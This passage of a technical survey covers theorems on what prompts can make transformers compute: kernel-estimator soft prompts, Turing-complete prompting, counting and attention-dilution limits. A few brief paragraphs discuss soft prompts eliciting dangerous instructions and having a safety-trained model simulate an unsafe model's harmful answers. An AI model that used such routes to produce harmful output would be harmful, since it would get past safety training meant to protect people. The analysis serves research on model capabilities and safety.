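They choose the prompt so that the network computes the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a method from 1964 for estimating a function from examples. Given n points xᵢ with known values yᵢ, the estimate at x is

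f̂(x) = Σᵢ kᵢ(x) yᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ(x), where kᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

This is an average of the known values in which nearby points count most. The bandwidth h determines how quickly a point's weight falls with distance. Suppose the function is x², the known points are 0, 1 and 2, and h is 0.5. At x = 1, the middle point has a weight of 1 and the other two have weights of 0.135. The estimate is (0.135 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0.135 × 4)/1.27, or about 1.21, while the true value is 1. More points and a smaller bandwidth would bring the estimate closer to the true value.

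Softmax attention is also an average with exponential weights. It will reproduce the estimator if each prompt vector pᵢ has the right exponent, called its logit, and the right value. To see what the logits should be, expand the square:

−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h² = −‖x‖²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h²

The first term on the right is the same for every example, so dividing by the total weight cancels it and leaves only the other two terms.

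The network appends a 1 to every query before attention. The logit of pᵢ is then x·(Apᵢ) + b·pᵢ, where the matrix A and the vector b come from the network's query and key weights, and the 1 is the source of the second term. The value that pᵢ contributes is c·pᵢ, where c comes from the value weights. Matching the estimator therefore takes three conditions:

Apᵢ = xᵢ/h²

b·pᵢ = −‖xᵢ‖²/2h²

c·pᵢ = yᵢ

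For the point 2 in the example, with value 4, the right sides are 8, −8 and 4. If queries have d entries, the conditions amount to d + 2 linear equations for each prompt vector. The unknowns are the entries of pᵢ, and there are usually many more of them than equations. (Most of the experiments used 256.)

Such a system has a solution for any right-hand sides if the rows of A, together with b and c, are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Random weights meet this condition with probability one, because a random vector has probability zero of falling in the smaller space that the others span. When there are many solutions, Hsu and Lai take the shortest vector. The condition doesn't depend on the function, so the same random network works for every function.

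The remaining obstacle is that in self-attention the query also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term to the average. In the example at x = 1, the three prompt vectors have weights of 1, 7.39 and 1 after the cancellation. If the query's own term has a weight of 20 and a value of −1, the output is about −0.29 instead of 1.21.

Adding a constant β to the right side of the second equation solves this by multiplying the weight of every prompt vector by e^β. The prompt vectors' weights relative to one another stay the same, but the query's own share shrinks. With β = 8, the output in the example is 1.211, compared with 1.213 for the estimator.

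### How the error falls with prompt length

Each prompt vector encodes one example, so the prompt is in effect a data set. Let D be the dimension of the region that the queries come from, and suppose the function is Lipschitz, which Hsu and Lai count as smoothness 1. The squared error then has two main sources. First, the examples that matter most to the average lie within a distance of about h from the query, and the function can change by an amount proportional to h over that distance, which adds about h² to the error. Second, only about nhᴰ of the n examples lie that close, so noise in their values adds about 1/(nhᴰ).

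A smaller bandwidth h reduces the first part and increases the second. They balance when h is n^(−1/(2+D)), which gives a mean squared error of order n^(−2/(2+D)). For smoothness α between 0 and 1, the error is of order n^(−2α/(2α + D)).

With smoothness 1 and dimension D = 4, the mean squared error is of order n^(−1/3), so halving it takes a prompt eight times as long. The typical error is the square root of this, of order n^(−1/6), so halving it takes a prompt 64 times as long, and dividing it by ten takes a prompt a million times as long. Real data may be easier, because D is the dimension of the region the data lie in, which can be smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, points on the surface of a sphere have three coordinates, but D is 2.

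These figures leave out a logarithmic factor in the theorem. In dimension 4, the factor is (log n)⁷, which makes the proven bound rise until n reaches about 1.3 billion, so a longer prompt improves the guarantee only beyond that point. The factor may come from the method of proof, since it hardly showed in experiments on the surface of a sphere, where the error fell at about the predicted rate of n^(−1/2). The results there were virtually indistinguishable from the estimator's.

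No method can achieve a better rate for all such functions from n noisy examples, except by logarithmic factors. This limit applies to learning from examples and doesn't set a minimum prompt length. Someone who already knows the function might be able to describe it with fewer vectors, but Hsu and Lai leave this open.

### What the constructions cost

The table compares the constructions for functions of four numbers that are Lipschitz or have bounded first derivatives. It omits logarithmic factors, and the comparison is rough because the papers measure error differently.

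| Construction | What is fixed | What is free | Growth in prompt length when the error halves | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Deep transformer, rebuilt for each error level | Soft prompt | 16 times | Number of layers exponential in prompt length |
| Petrov and colleagues | One attention head | Prefix | 65,536 times if the exponent is exactly 16 | More layers for longer sequences |
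| Hu and colleagues | One attention layer and feed-forward layers, rebuilt for each error level | Soft prompt | 16 times | Number of neurons exponential in prompt length |
| *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, first version | Seven-layer transformer | Soft prompt | 4 times | Entries exponential in the number of virtual layers |
| *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, second version | Eight-layer transformer | Soft prompt | None | Unlimited numerical precision |
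| Hsu and Lai | One random attention layer | Soft prompt | 64 times | Longer vectors as the prompt grows |

In the last construction, the prompt vectors get longer because a smaller bandwidth puts larger numbers on the right side of the equations, and β has to grow as well. In dimension 4, their length can grow as n^(1/3), so a prompt with eight times as many vectors may need vectors twice as long. Some of this growth is unavoidable. Meyer and colleagues prove that if the vectors have bounded length, a fixed transformer can take in only a limited amount of information from a prompt, however many vectors it has.

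Wider networks allow shorter prompt vectors, but only up to a point if the steps before and after attention are also random. In that case, the query's own term gets stronger with width, so β has to grow to suppress it. When Hsu and Lai increased the width in their experiments, the longest prompt vector first got shorter, then longer.

Long vectors make the construction hard to apply to real models, most of which rescale every vector before attention. Hsu and Lai leave this rescaling to future work, along with feed-forward layers and additional attention layers. Their query is also a single vector. With a longer query, the prompt could not change the proportions in which each query token divides its attention among the query's tokens, at least in the first layer.

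### From vectors to text

A proof that a suitable soft prompt exists does not apply to text prompts. For instance, suppose a person can prompt the random attention layer only with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, each with a fixed embedding. Each token then acts as an example with a fixed value and a fixed logit for each query. Repeating a token increases its weight but doesn't change its value.

The output is still an average of values, so if the values of all the tokens and of the query lie between −3 and 3, no typed prompt of any length can make the network output 5. A soft prompt can, because the third equation allows any value. The same network is therefore a universal approximator with soft prompts but not with text.

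Text prompts can do more in some transformers than in others. Qiu and colleagues proved in 2024 that text prompts can make one specially built transformer compute any computable function. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) nevertheless describes prompting for discrete functions as unexplored.

These theorems also don't establish what a soft prompt can do in a trained language model. Meyer and colleagues object that the earlier constructions use artificial weights and don't capture how pretrained models behave. Hsu and Lai's proof is less open to this objection because its condition can be checked for any given one-layer network, trained or not. But there is no comparable theorem for a deep language model. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity result covers deep networks, but it allows a new input for every output.

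The random network also shows that a soft prompt can succeed without drawing on anything the model has learned. An untrained network contains no information about the target function, so all of that information comes from the prompt. If a soft prompt makes a trained model produce dangerous instructions, their content may have come from the model's training or from the prompt's vectors.

Finally, the ability to approximate every continuous function is less useful for tasks in which similar queries have very different answers. For example, 391 is 17 × 23, but 397 is prime. A kernel prompt can't classify a number as prime or composite based on its neighbors, so it needs an example for nearly every number it might receive, even though a short program could test any number for factors.

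## Can text alone program a fixed transformer?

Qiu and colleagues prove their theorem by designing a transformer's weights so that it can run any program written in its prompt. The theorem does not establish whether a trained language model can do the same.

### Why the model has to write out its steps

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough steps and memory.

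A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations before producing a token. Many computations need more successive operations as the input grows. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 result showing that transformers that answer immediately cannot even determine, for strings of arbitrary length, whether the number of ones is odd.

Chain of thought, in which the model generates intermediate tokens before the answer, removes this limit. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as working memory and the computation can continue as long as necessary.

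### A program and its trace

In their theorem, Qiu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) use a simple programming language for a machine with two tapes, A and B. Each cell holds 0 or 1. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell has a certain value, or halt. The prompt lists the instructions, and the transformer records each instruction as it carries it out.

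The table shows a program in this language that flips every bit of its input. On the tape, 10 stands for an input bit of 0, 11 stands for an input bit of 1, and 00 marks blank space. The last column traces the program on the input 0, which starts as 10 on the tape.

| Instruction | Tokens in the prompt | Meaning | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AR | Move right on tape A | AR |
| 1 | A? + + + @ | If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 4 | / |
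| 2 | A1 | Write 1 | A1 |
| 3 | A? + + @ | If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 5 | = + + @ |
| 4 | A0 | Write 0 | Skipped |
| 5 | AR | Move right on tape A | AR |
| 6 | A? - - - - - - @ | If the cell holds 1, jump back to instruction 0 | / |
| 7 | # | Halt | # |

The slash means that a jump condition failed, and the equals sign means that it held. The plus or minus signs give the length of the jump. The tape now contains 11, so the transformer writes the answer, 1, between two marker tokens. If the input had a second bit, instruction 6 would send the transformer back to the start, so the same prompt works for inputs of any length. The vocabulary has 23 tokens.

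The text also gives the input as program steps, as if an earlier program had put it on the tape. To supply a 0, the steps move the head two cells right and two cells left, write a 1, and jump to instruction 0.

The trace lists moves and writes but not the tape's contents, so the transformer must compute what the current cell holds. The head's position is the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. Attention computes averages instead of sums, so the transformer finds the average move and then rescales it to remove the effect of the text's length. Attention can then find earlier steps when the head was in the same place.

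### What the construction costs

If a two-tape Turing machine computes a function in t steps, the transformer needs a number of tokens proportional to t. For machines with more tapes, it may need up to t log t tokens, because it has to simulate them with two tapes. The constant factor depends on the program. A two-tape machine with 100 working states becomes a program of 2,701 instructions, and a jump over 100 instructions takes 100 plus signs.

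The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but Qiu and colleagues also work out how much precision is enough. In a text of I tokens, the attention scores the transformer must distinguish can differ by as little as about 1/I⁵. For 1,000 tokens, that difference is about 10⁻¹⁵, which takes about 50 bits to resolve. A million tokens would take about 100 bits, while language models commonly use 16-bit numbers. The construction also uses hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, however small its lead.

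The weights make this transformer an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An earlier paper, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, also presents a transformer whose weights were chosen for this purpose, and describes the input as a punchcard containing instructions and memory.

### Can a trained model run a universal machine?

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested a trained model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They started from a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. Theirs has only 15 states and two tape symbols.

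They translated it into a Lag system, which keeps its memory in a queue of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, finds the matching rule, adds the rule's output to the end of the queue and deletes the first symbol. The translation has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, and each symbol is written as a pair of tokens.

It took some experimentation to find a single system prompt, containing all the rules, that worked. Given this prompt followed by the two symbols of each rule in turn, Gemini produced the right output for all 2,027 rules, with the temperature at zero and the random seeds fixed.

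This is stronger evidence than a test on a sample, because the model's input at every step of a computation is the same system prompt followed by one of these 2,027 pairs. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, it will be correct over a run of any length.

The computation needs a loop outside the model, although the abstract describes it as universal computation "without external intervention". The loop stores the queue, gives the model two symbols at a time, and stops when a halting symbol appears. It adds each output to the far end of the queue, whereas ordinary decoding puts a new token directly after the text the model has just read.

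The queue must also be able to grow. If every step deleted one symbol and added one, the system could never use more memory than its input did, so it would not be Turing-complete. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols, which lets the queue grow.

Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that the same kind of loop can make a 4-gram model universal, though such a model is only a table that predicts each token from the three before it. Gemini therefore adds little to the computation beyond reliably looking up rules in a long prompt.

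The method is also slow. With 100 symbols in the queue, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes 980,400. If the model made an error in one call in a million, a single move to the right would have only about a 38% chance of being correct.

Errors are a problem when models run programs without such a loop. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) graded 20 language models on writing out every step of simple programs. The models had trouble staying correct over many steps, although accuracy was higher with larger models and longer reasoning.

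### Memory

A deployed language model is not literally Turing-complete, because its context window is fixed. With greedy decoding, the next token depends only on the contents of the window. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a window of 128,000 allow 10⁵¹²⁰⁰⁰ different contents. A model that runs for more steps than that must repeat earlier contents and then loop forever. A laptop has the same kind of limit, since its memory is also finite.

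Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs of Turing-completeness concern a family of models, in which longer inputs get a model with a larger window or higher precision. A deployed system is a single model plus a method for choosing what goes into its window, and the system's computational power depends heavily on that method. If the system replaces old text with summaries that fit in the window, its memory stays constant. If it keeps a queue and adds one token per step, its memory is proportional to the length of the input. If it can run Python programs, it is Turing-complete whatever the model does.

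*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) relates a transformer's window length to a Turing machine's memory. Li and Wang fix both the number of parameters and their precision. They prove that, for yes-or-no problems, such transformers with a window proportional to s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with tape proportional to s, provided that s is at least the length of the input.

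A Turing machine can easily simulate the transformer by storing the last s tokens and calculating the next one. Conversely, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by using its window as a queue that holds the tape. At each step, attention reads the oldest token in the window, the feed-forward layer applies the machine's rule, and the result becomes the newest token. If the simulated machine is universal, one such transformer can run any program given in its prompt. The program must circulate through the queue with the rest of the tape, because the original prompt soon slides out of the window.

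Li and Wang's transformer identifies the oldest token by its position, so the position encoding has to change whenever the window gets longer, but the other parameters stay the same. The construction generates about s tokens for each step of the machine. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), also by Li and Wang, reduces this to about s^c, where a larger network makes c as small as desired. If s is one million and c is 0.1, that is about four tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

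### Precision

Most of these proofs use hardmax attention, while real models use softmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers are also Turing-complete if they can generate intermediate steps. But according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026), the number of tokens in that construction grows exponentially with the number of machine steps.

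Brösamle and Eckstein use softmax and round the numbers inside the network. They avoid tiny differences between attention scores by writing positions in binary, with a separate entry for each digit. The network's depth and width must then grow with the logarithm of the number of machine steps, but the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Limited precision is therefore not a practical obstacle if the designer can choose the weights.

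They also trained small transformers to imitate a Sudoku-solving algorithm. A six-layer network trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did poorly on the longer ones. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. A larger network that regularly replaced its working with a summary solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, each of which took between 1 and 9 million tokens. This fits the theory, which requires the context window to hold only the current state of the computation, not its whole history.

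Fixed precision does matter if the model must stay the same as inputs get longer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Rounding eventually makes position encodings repeat and turns small attention weights into zeros. This doesn't contradict Li and Wang, who adjust the position encoding for each window length.

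Qiao and colleagues also prove that transformers with fixed precision become Turing-complete as parts of an agent, meaning a loop that calls them repeatedly and stores the results in an outside memory. They tested three models, none of them among today's strongest, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, both as agents and answering in one response. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher. On short expressions the agents sometimes did worse, since each extra call is another chance to make an error.

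The table compares the main constructions for a computation that takes t machine steps and uses s cells of tape.

| Result | Weights | What has to grow | Tokens or calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Designed | Window and precision | About t log t tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | Designed | Window and precision | Exponentially many tokens in t |
| Li and Wang | Designed | Window, with a matching position encoding | About t × s tokens, later t × s^c |
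| Brösamle and Eckstein | Designed | Window, depth and width, and very slowly precision | About t tokens |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Trained | Queue outside the model | Up to about n³ calls per machine step with n symbols in the queue |
| Qiao and colleagues | Designed | Memory outside the model | About t rounds of the loop |

### Does the behavior come from the prompt or the model?

If a model can run any program, some prompt will make it answer every question with an insult. But the program in that prompt has to contain the insults or a method for generating them. The transformer that Qiu and colleagues built can't supply them, because it was never trained on any.

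In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, a few sentences can be enough because the model already has a component that produces the behavior.

The length of the prompt helps show whether the content of an output comes from the model's weights or from the prompt. If ten words get a model to write detailed instructions for making a poison, most of the detail must come from its weights. But if the prompt has to be as long as a program that prints those instructions, a successful prompt may show only that the model can run programs.

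The prompt doesn't always have to contain a method for solving the problem. Li and Wang note that a transformer could run Levin's universal search, which tries possible programs until one solves the problem. The prompt would still have to define the problem, including what counts as a solution.

Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that an untrained language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer. They have not proved this, but if it is true, a model's universality is not evidence of what it has learned.

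In principle, the universal machine that Gemini simulated could run a second language model whose weights were written on the tape. If that model had no safety training, Gemini would compute the second model's harmful answers one rule at a time. Those answers would reflect the second model's dispositions rather than Gemini's, because Gemini would only be acting as the computer that runs it.

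## What can no prompt of limited length do?

A prompt that programs a transformer can be as long as the program requires. If the length is limited, a counting argument is enough to show that some outputs can't be produced by any prompt, whatever the model's weights. Other limits come from how softmax attention spreads over a long text. These limits depend on the model, and their proofs may apply only to texts far longer than any context window.

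### Counting prompts and outputs

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces at most one output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, so these prompts can produce at most about one in 10⁵⁰ of those strings. Prompts of up to 19 tokens can produce at most about one in 100,000.

Sampling the model's output barely changes the limit on how many strings prompts can reach. After any given prompt, at most two strings can have a probability of one half or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more. Accepting the lower probability therefore raises the limit only about as much as lengthening the prompt by little more than one token. Yu and colleagues use this argument to prove a result that holds for every transformer and every query. For every answer length of seven tokens or more,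 they show that at least one answer of that length has a probability below one half after any prompt up to 90% as long as the answer.

A model that copies reliably comes close to this limit. An instruction to repeat a text exactly takes perhaps ten tokens, so a prompt of n + 10 tokens will usually make the model output a given string of n tokens, although the content then comes from the prompt rather than the model. For nearly all strings, the shortest successful prompt is therefore about as long as the string.

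Counting excludes most arbitrary strings, nearly all of which are gibberish, but it doesn't exclude behaviors that are easy to describe. A short prompt can produce a thousand zeros, the opening digits of pi or a famous poem that the model has memorized, because each of these has a short description that the model can expand. Even ordinary prose is compressible. If there were about e^(2n) plausible English texts of n tokens, compared with e^(11.5n) strings in all, there would be enough prompts of n/5 tokens to give each text its own. A behavior such as rudeness is easier to reach than any single text, since a vast number of strings count as rude and the prompt has to produce only one of them.

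The same counting argument applies to a task with many queries. Fifty queries with arbitrary four-token answers have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, so some sets need a prompt of about 200 tokens. Yu and colleagues prove that roughly this length is enough if one can design the transformer for these queries and this maximum answer length. The transformer stores every possible set of answers, and the prompt selects one.

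### Attention dilution

Because softmax attention weights are positive and add up to one, each additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the score of one relevant token exceeds the scores of all the others by a gap g. In a text of n tokens, its share of the attention is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that, for a fixed gap, this share tends to zero as the text grows. How quickly it shrinks depends heavily on the gap.

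| Score gap | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% | 2% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97% | 77% |

*LaPA²* (2025) uses the term "attention dilution" for the way a fixed-length prefix gets a smaller share of the attention as the text gets longer. If attention scores have the same distribution at every position, a prefix of 20 vectors gets 1% of the attention on average when the text is 2,000 tokens long.

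Yu and colleagues show that no fixed transformer of the kind they study can avoid dilution once the input is long enough. Its vocabulary is finite, so the vectors in its layers have length at most some number A. If B is the most that the attention matrices can stretch a vector, every score lies between −A²B and A²B, so any two scores differ by at most 2A²B. Enough additional tokens will therefore outweigh any one token. The rest of the network can magnify the difference that token still makes only by a fixed factor.

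### Short prompts and long answers

Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt whose length grows as the square root of the answer's length changes the average loss per token by less than any chosen ε, if the answer is long enough. Such a prompt could have 100 tokens for an answer of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 for an answer of a million. The prompt can strongly affect the first tokens, but its effect on token i + 1 falls at least as fast as 1/iᵘ, for any u below 1.

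The paper's conclusion that short prompts do little to help a model with long tasks it can't already do is stronger than its theorem supports. A change of 0.01 per token in the natural log of the probability adds up to 100 over 10,000 tokens, which is enough to multiply the probability of the whole answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

The loss also scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, so it understates much of what a short prompt does. Suppose a few words ask for an answer in French. They matter for the first word or two, and after that the French text itself keeps the model writing French. If the request raises the probability of the first word from 0.001 to nearly 1 and has no effect on later words, the average loss over 10,000 tokens falls by only 0.0007, even though the request determined the language of the entire answer.

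### Long prompts and the query

A very long prompt causes the opposite problem, because it takes attention away from the query. Yu and colleagues compare two queries of the same length that end in the same token, such as a question mark. They prove that, for any answer longer than the queries, a long enough prompt makes the answer's loss almost the same after either query. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The model's answers may still vary between runs, but the query has almost no influence on them.

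The last tokens must match because the model computes its next token from the last token's vector, and dilution doesn't remove that vector. The difference between the two losses is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, divided by the prompt's length. An answer twice as long therefore needs a prompt four times as long for the same guarantee.

Suppose ten such queries have ten different answers. With a long enough prompt, the model's output distribution is nearly the same for every query, so the probabilities it gives the ten correct answers can't add up to much more than 1. The average loss therefore can't be much below log 10, or about 2.3, which is the loss of a model that ignores the query and gives each answer a probability of 0.1.

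### A task that defeats every text prompt

These arguments lead to Yu and colleagues' most general limit, that no fixed transformer can be prompted with text to solve every task. Two queries of equal length can have answers that begin with the same long string y and differ only in the final token. For example, both answers might be the same 10,000-line table, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

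There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, and each makes only finitely many strings probable. Some string y is therefore out of reach for all of them, and a prompt that works for this y has to be longer. The query then sits between a long prompt and a long answer, and the model's probabilities for the final token are almost the same after both queries. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 after the first query, "no" can have only about 0.4 after the second. The average loss can't be much below log 2, or 0.69, which is the loss from guessing between the two at random. (The proof uses a threshold of 0.60 to leave a margin.)

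The theorem covers prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answer's length, but its proof never uses this limit, so the proof rules out text prompts of any length. The proof does need answers of unlimited length, so the transformer that stores every set of answers up to a maximum length doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Prompts proportional to the answer

If the prompt's length is a fixed fraction of the answer's length, its share of the text doesn't shrink to zero as the answer grows. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-layer network that averages over the whole text and keeps outputting token 2 as long as token 1 makes up a large enough share. If the prompt has as many copies of token 1 as the answer has tokens, those copies still make up about half of the text at the end. If the prompt's length grew only as the square root of the answer's length, their share would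 fall toward zero.

A second network of this kind remains sensitive to the query under a proportional prompt. Both results show only that some transformers avoid the two problems, and Yu and colleagues note that others do not. If the prompt is shorter than the answer, there are also fewer possible prompts than answers, so some answers remain unreachable. Yu and colleagues' practical advice to keep prompts proportional to answers therefore goes further than their theorems.

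They also tested prompts of different lengths on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was a request for a strict step-by-step proof. The proportional prompt was a hint condensed from the solution, about a tenth as long as the answer. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved in one attempt.

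| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short request | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

This is weak evidence about length, because the hints contain the main idea of each solution and the short request contains no information about the problem. The drop in the last row suggests that models sometimes pick the wrong hint. In one case, a model followed a counting method meant for another problem. But every model did much better with all 90 hints than with none, so the query still influenced their answers despite the long prompt.

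### How much a prompt can store

Limits on soft prompts also apply to text prompts. Wang and colleagues built a deep transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class. They also found a task with two examples that a single attention layer can't learn from a prompt, however long. The inputs in both examples end in the same token, so the vectors the prompt adds to the two outputs differ only by a positive factor.

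Suppose that without a prompt, the layer outputs (1, 0, 0) for the first query and (0, 1, 0) for the second, and the targets are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Only the prompt can change the third entry, and it pushes that entry in the same direction for both queries, so no prompt can make it positive for one and negative for the other. In experiments with similar tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length.

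In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer and colleagues show that this failure also occurs in layers with several attention heads. They also use a version of the counting argument to prove two limits for transformers of any depth. There are infinitely many soft prompts, but two prompts that are close enough together produce outputs that differ by less than the allowed error ε, so only finitely many prompts of a given length are usefully different.

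Let L be the most that the transformer can magnify a change in its input, and let no vector be longer than r. Suppose a prompt of p vectors has to store k input-output pairs, each with an output of m vectors. Most sets of outputs are out of reach if

k > (p/m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

With L = 10, r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the ratio of logarithms is about 2.3. A prompt of 100 vectors can then store at most about 45 arbitrary pairs with outputs of five vectors. Beyond that, the share of output sets that a prompt of this length can produce shrinks exponentially as pairs are added. The number of pairs a prompt can store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length.

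The paper's other theorem shows that prompts of all lengths together offer only a finite number of choices when differences in output of at most ε are ignored. If each vector includes its position, attention depends only on the proportions in which different vectors occur in the text. A longer prompt allows finer proportions, but beyond some length the finer differences change the output by no more than ε.

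The ceiling is much too high to explain why models get worse as their context grows, although Meyer and colleagues present the theorem as the first formal proof of this familiar observation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the ceiling is about (2Lr)ᵈ pairs, where d is the number of entries in each vector. With L = 10, r = 1 and d = 768, that is about 10⁹⁹⁹ pairs. Real models may run out of memory far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. Like the first counting argument, both theorems concern arbitrary outputs and don't rule out a short prompt that specifies a long list with a simple pattern.

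### Why the universality proofs still hold

Yu and colleagues say their negative theorem doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' proof because that proof uses a specially built transformer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the negative theorem covers every transformer of the kind it defines, including specially built ones. The cap on prompt length doesn't explain it either, because the negative theorem can be proved without the cap.

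The two papers differ in three other ways. Qiu and colleagues use hardmax attention, so extra tokens never dilute the weight on the highest-scoring one. Their transformer writes out intermediate steps, and a separate procedure extracts the answer. Finally, they require only that each correct token be the most probable one. If dilution leaves "yes" with a probability of 50.01% after one query and 49.99% after another, greedy decoding can still answer both correctly, because exact arithmetic preserves such small differences, but the average loss stays near 0.69.

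The proofs for soft prompts avoid the limits in other ways. Hsu and Lai let the prompt vectors grow longer with the required accuracy, so no fixed A limits the attention scores. Their query is also a single vector, so it is the last token. It determines how attention is divided among the prompt vectors, so the prompt can take nearly all the attention while the output still depends on the query.

The table shows what each result holds fixed.

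| Result | Transformer | Prompt | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Fixed, with softmax and bounded scores | Text | High probability for answers of any length, with no intermediate steps |
| Meyer and colleagues | Fixed, with softmax | Vectors of bounded length | Small error on arbitrary sets of outputs |
| Qiu and colleagues | Fixed, with hardmax and exact arithmetic | Text | Correct greedy output after intermediate steps |
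| Wang and colleagues, universality | Rebuilt for each error level | Vectors | Small average error on inputs of fixed length |
| Hsu and Lai | Fixed, with softmax and random weights | Vectors of growing length | Small error for a query of one vector |

### Do the limits matter at today's context lengths?

The counting limits apply at any length, but the dilution limits apply only once a text is long enough, and the required length depends on the model. If attention scores can range from −10 to 10, one token can have e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the weight of another. A single query token could then receive as much attention as a prompt of several hundred million tokens. Yu and colleagues' bounds are looser still. Some of them contain the factor e^(4A²B), which is about 10¹⁷ in this example, and every layer adds further factors. The dilution theorems may therefore guarantee nothing about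 a real model at a million tokens.

Dilution may affect real models at much shorter prompt lengths, since their attention scores can be far below the maximum. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to find the document in its prompt that best answers a query. On one data set, it chose the right document 95.8% of the time with about 45,000 tokens of documents, but only 0.2% of the time with about a million. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual attention heads still ranked that document first more often than the model chose it, so some of the information was present but too diluted to determine the output.

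The model was small and had been trained on only 256 documents at a time, compared with 10,000 in the largest test, so part of the collapse may be due to inputs longer than those it was trained on. The task also gets harder as the collection grows. A conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately, was trained on the same data and found the right document only 20.2% of the time in the largest test.

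Developers can also change the attention mechanism, for example by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the text's length n, which turns a gap of g into a weight ratio of nᵍ. A token with a gap of 1.5 then gets 99.9% of the attention in a text of a million tokens, instead of almost none. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) calls score scaling that grows with length a classical device in long-context models. A model that uses it has no fixed limit on its scores, so Yu and colleagues' proofs don't apply to it as they stand. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one scaling factor can't suit every attention head, because different heads need different amounts of focus.

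Another remedy replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that this consistently helps with long texts. Some attention may still be wasted on "sinks", tokens that receive weight without contributing useful information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that losing half the attention to a sink does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the remaining half is spread over far more tokens.

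Gollapudi and colleagues combined logarithmic scaling with a rule that restricts some layers to selected documents. At a million tokens, this raised their model's success rate from 0.2% to 20.0%, nearly matching the conventional search model. Much of the collapse therefore came from a form of attention that developers can change, and only the limits from counting would apply to every possible design.

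## What changes under truncated sampling and finite precision?

A short prompt or diluted attention limits what a model can do with its input, and the last step, which turns scores into a token, adds other limits. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, but many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and computers round very small numbers to zero. The layer that computes the scores also restricts which probability distributions are possible, even in exact arithmetic.

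### Three rules for removing tokens

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

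The table applies each rule to an invented model with four tokens, after two different prompts.

| Rule | After "She filled the cup with" | After "She filled the pen with" |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | tea 50%, coffee 30%, juice 14%, ink 6% | ink 92%, tea 4%, coffee 3%, juice 1% |
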